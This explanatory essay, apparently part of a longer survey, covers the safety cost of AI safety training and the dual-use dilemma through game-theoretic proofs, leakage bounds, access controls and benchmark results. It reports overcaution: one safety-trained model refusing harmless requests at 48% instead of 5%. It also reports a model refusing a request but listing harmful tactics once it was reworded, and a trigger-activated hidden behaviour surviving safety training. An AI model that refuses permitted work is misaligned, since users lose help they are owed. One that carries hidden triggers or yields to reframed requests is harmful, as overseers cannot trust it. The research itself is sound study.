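A model that has lost no capability in safety training may still have to withhold help, because it often cannot tell why someone is asking. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but it listed such tactics when the user claimed to expect this treatment and asked how to recognize it. Someone who wanted to use the tactics could make the second request too.

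The assistant might instead look for advice that helps the target but not the bully, such as keeping notes or talking to a manager. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in one mathematical model, an assistant cannot always avoid the trade-off this way.

### Advice that both sides can read

In the model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Each picks an action, possibly at random, without seeing the other's choice. The defender's best strategy maximizes the average payoff the defender can guarantee whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's best strategy minimizes the highest average payoff the defender can get. Both players know all the payoffs but may lack the computing power to work out these strategies. An AI that has enough computing power advises them.

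Mattsson and colleagues proved that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender compute their best strategy.
2. Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker still can't compute theirs.
3. No situational awareness: the AI doesn't know who is asking, so both players get the same advice and can interpret it.

The theorem covers almost all zero-sum games, and assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can.

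A small example shows how the proof works. A guard can watch a warehouse, watch an office or walk between them, and a burglar chooses one building. The table gives the chance that the burglary fails.

| Guard's action | Burglar picks the warehouse | Burglar picks the office |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the warehouse | 90% | 30% |
| Watch the office | 10% | 70% |
| Walk between them | 50% | 40% |

The AI advises the guard to watch each building half the time, which stops half of all burglaries whichever building the burglar picks. A burglar who reads this advice learns that walking between the buildings is not part of the guard's best strategy. Against the burglar's best strategy, no action stops more than 50% of burglaries, and the guard's mixture stops exactly 50%, so both actions in it must stop exactly 50%. If the burglar picks the warehouse with probability x, then

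0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.1x + 0.7(1 − x),

which gives x = 1/3. With more actions there are more equations, but in almost all games they have exactly one solution. The hard part is finding out which actions belong in the best strategies, and the advice reveals that.

### How hard must the game be?

Solving such equations is a problem in DET, a class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. Finding a best strategy from scratch is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists conjecture that DET is smaller than P. If the two classes were equal, an attacker who could solve every problem in DET would not need the advice, and withholding it would protect nobody. The theorem would still be true, but the conflict would have nothing to do with what the AI tells people.

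If the attacker does need the advice, any two of the conditions can hold together. The AI can advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or say nothing.

Ordinary software can solve games with thousands of actions, so a second version of the theorem fits real attackers better. The defender divides resources of different strengths between a left and a right target, and the attacker sends a force equal to half their total strength against one of them. The defender wins a tie on the right, while a tie on the left is settled at random. The best strategies depend on whether the resources can be split exactly in half, as 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 can, because 6 + 9 = 3 + 5 + 7. With many resources, no fast method can always find such a split unless P = NP. But the defender's best strategy uses an exact split if there is one, so an attacker who reads the strategy can check for one by adding up the strengths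 on each side. If the split is exact, the attacker should pick the left target two thirds of the time instead of half.

### What the theorem leaves open

A guard who follows the advice still stops half of all burglaries, however much the burglar calculates. The advice does more harm to a guard who never saw it. If this guard always watches the warehouse and the burglar would otherwise have tossed a coin, the advice lowers the chance of stopping the burglary from 60% to 50%.

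The conditions are also all-or-nothing. An assistant that helps fully in every game but one fails the first condition, and the theorem puts no lower bound on how much it might help attackers. Nor does the theorem show how much harm could be prevented by giving slightly less help. In games that players can write out as a table, near-perfect strategies are much easier to find than perfect ones. If each player has 1,000 actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a standard learning method brings both players within 0.05 of their best guarantees after about 5,500 rounds of simulated play, without any advice.

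Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could give deliberately imperfect advice, but they expect commercial pressure against this because honest users would also get worse advice. A defender with more computing power than the attacker might also avoid the problem, because the AI could give a hint that only the defender can use.

### When the secret is a fact

Their second model does give numbers. In it, the players lack information rather than computing power. A treasure worth 1 is in one of two places with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Each player searches one place. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise, the players share it equally.

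Without advice, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always goes there and the attacker guesses right half the time. The defender then gets 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3/4. If the AI tells both, both go to the treasure and the defender gets 1/2. So if the AI can't advise the defender privately, the defender loses the entire 1/4 gain from the advice.

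In practice, people ask separately and some never ask. Suppose a share d of defenders and a share a of attackers get the answer. A defender who doesn't know the location but faces an attacker who does expects only 1/4, so the average over all defenders is

1/2 + (d − a)/4.

If 80% of defenders and 20% of attackers ask, answering everyone gives defenders an average of 0.65. With the shares reversed, the average is 0.35, and refusing everyone would be better.

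Sometimes the AI can avoid the loss by choosing what to reveal. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D. Only the defender's choice matters in A and B, and only the attacker's matters in C and D. The right choice differs between A and B, and also between C and D. A correct choice wins 1 for the player making it. Without advice, that player has to guess, so the defender expects 1/2. Full disclosure doesn't improve on this, because the defender always wins in A and B but always loses in C and D. If the AI reveals A and B but sends the same message in C and D, the defender always wins in A and B and wins half the time in C and D, for an average of 3/4. Private advice could not do better, since the defender has no influence in C and D.

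So the loss depends on whether the same fact is useful to both sides. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to real requests, arguing that developers should weigh how an answer would affect offence and defence instead of refusing whole topics. It can be difficult to help one side without helping the other. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best public disclosure is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games. In *SNEAK* (2026), language models had to write messages that would reveal a secret to an ally but not to an adversary. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the adversary more, and no model consistently did well on both. These results are for current models, so better ones may leak less.

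### When a helpful AI makes things worse

Outside zero-sum games, an AI that acts only to help the defender can still leave the defender worse off on average. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that can publicly prove a defender is strong will do so whenever it is true, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

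A binding rule that the AI must never discuss the defender's strength would restore the payoff of 2. The restriction helps because the attacker reacts to it. If the environment didn't react, a restriction couldn't raise the best achievable score. Private advice isn't always safe either. In a similar example, an AI that can inform the defender privately lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker expects an informed defender and changes tactics.

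### Putting a limit on what answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by how much an attacker learns. If the attacker's probability for an impermissible answer rises from p to p′, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′/p).

With logarithms to base 2, a rise in the attacker's confidence in an answer from 10% to 90% counts as about 2.9 bits of leakage, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03, because the attacker is still almost certain that the answer is wrong. The safety guarantee is that the expected leakage from one reply is at most ε, for any question the attacker asks and any prior beliefs in a given set. Over k replies, the total can reach kε, or more if the replies depend on one another in certain ways.

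One way to keep this guarantee is to return the real answer with probability t and a blank reply otherwise. If the most revealing answer leaks 1 bit and ε is 0.1, t is 10%, and honest users get on average a tenth of the usual benefit from replies handled this way.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an honest user can learn under any method that keeps the guarantee. The limit is the sum of ε, the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the attacker's question, and the amount the reply moves the attacker towards permissible conclusions. The proof splits what the user learns into information about the attacker's question, which the guarantee restricts, and information that the answer to that question would not provide.

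Suppose the honest user and the attacker want the same yes-or-no fact, both start out thinking either answer is equally likely, and the developer counts either answer as impermissible. The two extra amounts are then zero. With ε = 0.1, the user can learn at most 0.1 bits, which is enough to be right about 68% of the time. Without the guarantee, the user would be right every time. With the blank-reply method, the user is right only 55% of the time. An assistant that always replied, but was right only 68% of the time, would leak the same 0.1 bits. So of the 45 percentage points lost with blank replies, 32 come from the guarantee and 13 from the method.

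If the user's question is unrelated to the attacker's, the bound restricts the user much less or not at all. To apply the bound, a developer has to specify which answers are impermissible and what attackers already believe. Enforcing a limit with separate filters raises another problem, because *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful prompts and answers has computational limits.

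### Finding out who is asking

Mattsson and colleagues' theorem and Glukhov and colleagues' bound both assume that honest users and attackers get the same treatment. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) instead proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users. Even an imperfect check can help. In the treasure game, if everyone asks and a check admits 90% of defenders and 10% of attackers, defenders average 0.70, compared with 0.75 for perfect private advice and 0.50 for public advice.

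Mattsson and colleagues suggest follow-up questions that a real target could answer more easily than an attacker. But an attacker can invent experiences, or behave well for several rounds, if the advice is worth more than the effort of pretending. If 90% of attackers also passed, the check would not help. The AI could also encrypt its advice so only the defender can read it, but it would first need to know which key is the defender's.

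OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a programme that gives approved security workers models with fewer restrictions. On OpenAI's own test of advanced cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to approved users, completed 95.0%, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference shows how much help a developer may withhold when it doesn't know who is asking, though completing a request doesn't necessarily improve anyone's security.

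One drawback of this for users is a loss of privacy. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants must pass a government ID check. An ID doesn't show what someone intends, so OpenAI also monitors use and requires legal attestations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the company's more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement that reduces what OpenAI can see of a customer's use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers could also ask for a statement of intended use, as many universities do for dual-use research. Anthropic's checks can collect images of the user and their identity document, and Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that users have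 objected.

The other drawback is that honest people who are not admitted lose the assistant's help. If a programme kept out every attacker but admitted only half of the defenders in the treasure game, those admitted would expect 0.75, and the rest would expect 0.50, as they would with no assistant. Some defenders may lack the money or staff to take part. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

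## How large is the safety cost measured in language models, and can it be reduced?

Most measurements of the alignment tax in language models compare a model's benchmark scores before and after safety training. Others count the harmless requests that a safety-trained model refuses, or the extra computation that its safeguards use. All of these measurements are of existing systems, which may not be the best possible.

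The measured performance loss from safety training can be higher or lower than the true loss, which is the gap between the best possible model and the best possible safe model. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test before safety training and 65 after it, a measured loss of 5 points. If no model could score above 70 and better safety training would have kept the score there, the true loss is zero. If the best possible model would score 90 and the best safe one 75, the true loss is 15 points.

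*Who Pays More for Safety?* edits the weights of four safety-trained models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, to remove the internal direction linked to refusal. Each edited model keeps most of its abilities, but it is not the model its developer would have built with no safety requirement, so it doesn't show how well that model would have performed.

Early measurements gave mixed results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, got worse at some language tests after training on human preferences, and that mixing in some of the original training data greatly reduced the decline. A later study found that such training lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

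### A large loss in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The main model tested, s1.1-32B, was an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang's team trained it for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. Each DirectRefusal example has a harmful question, the same short passage of reasoning and a refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning instead.

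They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500). They also asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and used another model to grade the answers.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
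| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average score by 31 points and left the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. Its examples may have taught the model to stop reasoning too soon, but that may not be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

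SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but it left the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did. For a fair comparison, Canale proposes measuring the capability lost at a fixed safety target. Huang and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this. If a developer sent a random half of requests to the original model and the rest to the DirectRefusal version, the combined system would produce about as many harmful answers as SafeChain, with an average score of about 48%. SafeChain scores 56%, so at this level of safety at least 8 points of the combined system's loss come from the cruder method.

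Two other reasoning models built from the same original model also lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one lost 1 point and the other lost 8. The rate of harmful answers from the model that lost 8 points went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so its loss cannot be explained by a gain in safety.

To Huang and colleagues, the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes, and notes that the methods then available reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with that definition.

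### Training that protects other abilities

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (February 2026) describes a method that keeps safety training from moving the model in directions that affect general abilities. The method needs only 100 to 200 examples of each ability to estimate those directions.

On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary safety training raised the score on a test of resisting harmful requests from 45% to 96%, but lowered the score for following instructions from 64% to 52%. The new method raised the safety score to 97% and left the instruction-following score at 64%. It did less well on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the instruction-following score fell from 67% to 58%. Ordinary training lowered that score further, to 43%, but gave a safety score of nearly 100%, compared with 94% for the new method. The new method also lowered Qwen's score on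 MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3 points, twice as much as ordinary training did. In one comparison, training with the new method took about 60% longer, which is a development tax in Leike's terms.

SafeSteer (June 2026), Li and colleagues' method that imitates a steered model, directly changes the model's probabilities for only 50 words and word fragments. On the same Qwen model, it cut the average rate of harmful answers across seven tests from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average of five capability scores rose from 68.9 to 69.2. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, harmful answers fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%, and capability fell by half a point. None of the four models tested lost as much as one point of capability.

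Rates of harmful answers were low from the start because developers had already trained these models to refuse. SafeSteer depends on their ability to refuse, so the comparison leaves out any performance lost to the original safety training. Li and colleagues tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while models were first learning from text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and, for one of them, added synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act safely. These documents made up about 1% of the text. When asked to choose between a safe and a harmful action in such situations, the ordinary model picked the harmful one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On questions that the documents did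 not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%.

Both models then went through the same later training, which included safety examples, after which the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven capability tests and the other model averaged 45%. Adding the documents only near the end of the initial training gave 47%. This comparison is closer to the definition of the alignment tax than a before-and-after comparison, because each model had its own full training run. But Tice and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each kind, so some of the loss of 2 to 4 points may be chance. The safety test is also simple. The model chooses between two written options, so choosing at random would give a harmful answer 50% of the time, and the choice does not show what a model would do during a long task.

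### Good reasoning scores and needless refusals

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) provides the strongest evidence against an inevitable loss. Its method trains a reasoning model on safety, mathematics and coding together, and removes the part of each safety step that would lower reasoning performance. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 73.4% to 73.8%. STAR-1, an earlier method, lowered the same model's average to 68.7% and scored 87% on safety, compared with 94% for SAVeR². STAR-1's loss of nearly 5 points is therefore not a lower bound, since SAVeR² made the same model safer without it.

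However, averages can hide larger losses on individual tests. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score fell by less than a point, but the score on one of the coding tests fell from 40% to 34%.

Safety training also made the same model refuse far more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested it on three sets of harmless requests, many of which look suspicious, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, while the average score on two safety tests fell from 99% to 96%. STAR-1 did worse on both measures, refusing 35% and scoring 94% for safety, but 22% is still much higher than the original model's 5%. The reported reasoning scores also appear to come from the version that refused 48%, because the safety scores reported with them are identical to that version's.

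Ordinary users ask fewer suspicious-looking questions than these tests contain, so they would get fewer needless refusals. But a nurse asking about overdoses might get many, even if the model is as good at mathematics as before.

### The cost of a separate filter

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first such system. A version covering chemical weapons added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. Anthropic reported in its announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that this increase was not statistically significant. With a different set of rules about what to block, the same method wrongly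 refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the filter needs. A simple first check reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. They estimate that, for a 27-billion-parameter model, such a check takes about one twenty-thousandth of the computation of a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The check passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which helps decide what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

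| System | Computation relative to the first-generation design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100% | 0.073% |
| One large classifier for everything | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Check inside the model, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the first-generation design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop was about a third, and the clear improvement was in computation.

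Even if every one of these refusals was a mistake, the filter would wrongly block only one request in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, so the mistakes do not affect all users equally. The filter also targets only a narrow group of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter for every kind of harmful answer might refuse far more.

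### Why a tax near zero does not make a guarantee free

These methods reduce the number of harmful answers on a set of test questions, but none comes with a safety guarantee. A model that gave no harmful answers to 1,000 randomly chosen requests might still give almost 3,000 per million requests, and more if someone searched for its weaknesses.

Tests designed to find weaknesses give less reassuring results. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, an automated attack succeeded against the original Qwen model in 82% of cases, and still succeeded in 26% after one stage of safety training with the new method. Canale trained Qwen models of five sizes to show a hidden behaviour in response to a particular trigger. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples, but the behaviour survived training without the trigger at four of the five sizes. An ordinary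 safety test would not have included the trigger either, so it could have missed the behaviour.

Some safety tests have also become too easy to show differences between models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that 11 of 22 models refused every request on one test. It also finds that capability and safety scores are only weakly correlated among models from the same organization, which would be surprising if making a model safer always greatly reduced its capability. But the more capable models may also have had better safety training, which would hide such a loss.

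Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of reasoning ability, but they don't bound the number of harmful answers or limit how the model responds to an attacker. The proof applies to a smooth measure of reasoning performance. The bound adds up the squared size of every training step, so taking twice as many steps of half the size would halve the bound if the other quantities stayed the same.

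A model that refused every request could meet a very strict limit on harmful answers, but it would be useless. Today's models keep nearly all their usefulness but have no such limit, and the experiments do not show how much usefulness meeting one would require giving up. Image classifiers are a reason for caution, since those trained to withstand worst-case changes are still less accurate on ordinary pictures.

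Measuring the tax at a fixed success rate for attackers would come closer to measuring the cost of a guarantee. Canale did something similar with existing data on Pythia, a family of open models, used as classifiers. The computation needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Relative to model size, this defence therefore takes less computation as models grow. But the attack can still succeed up to a tenth of the time, and a stronger attack could succeed more often.
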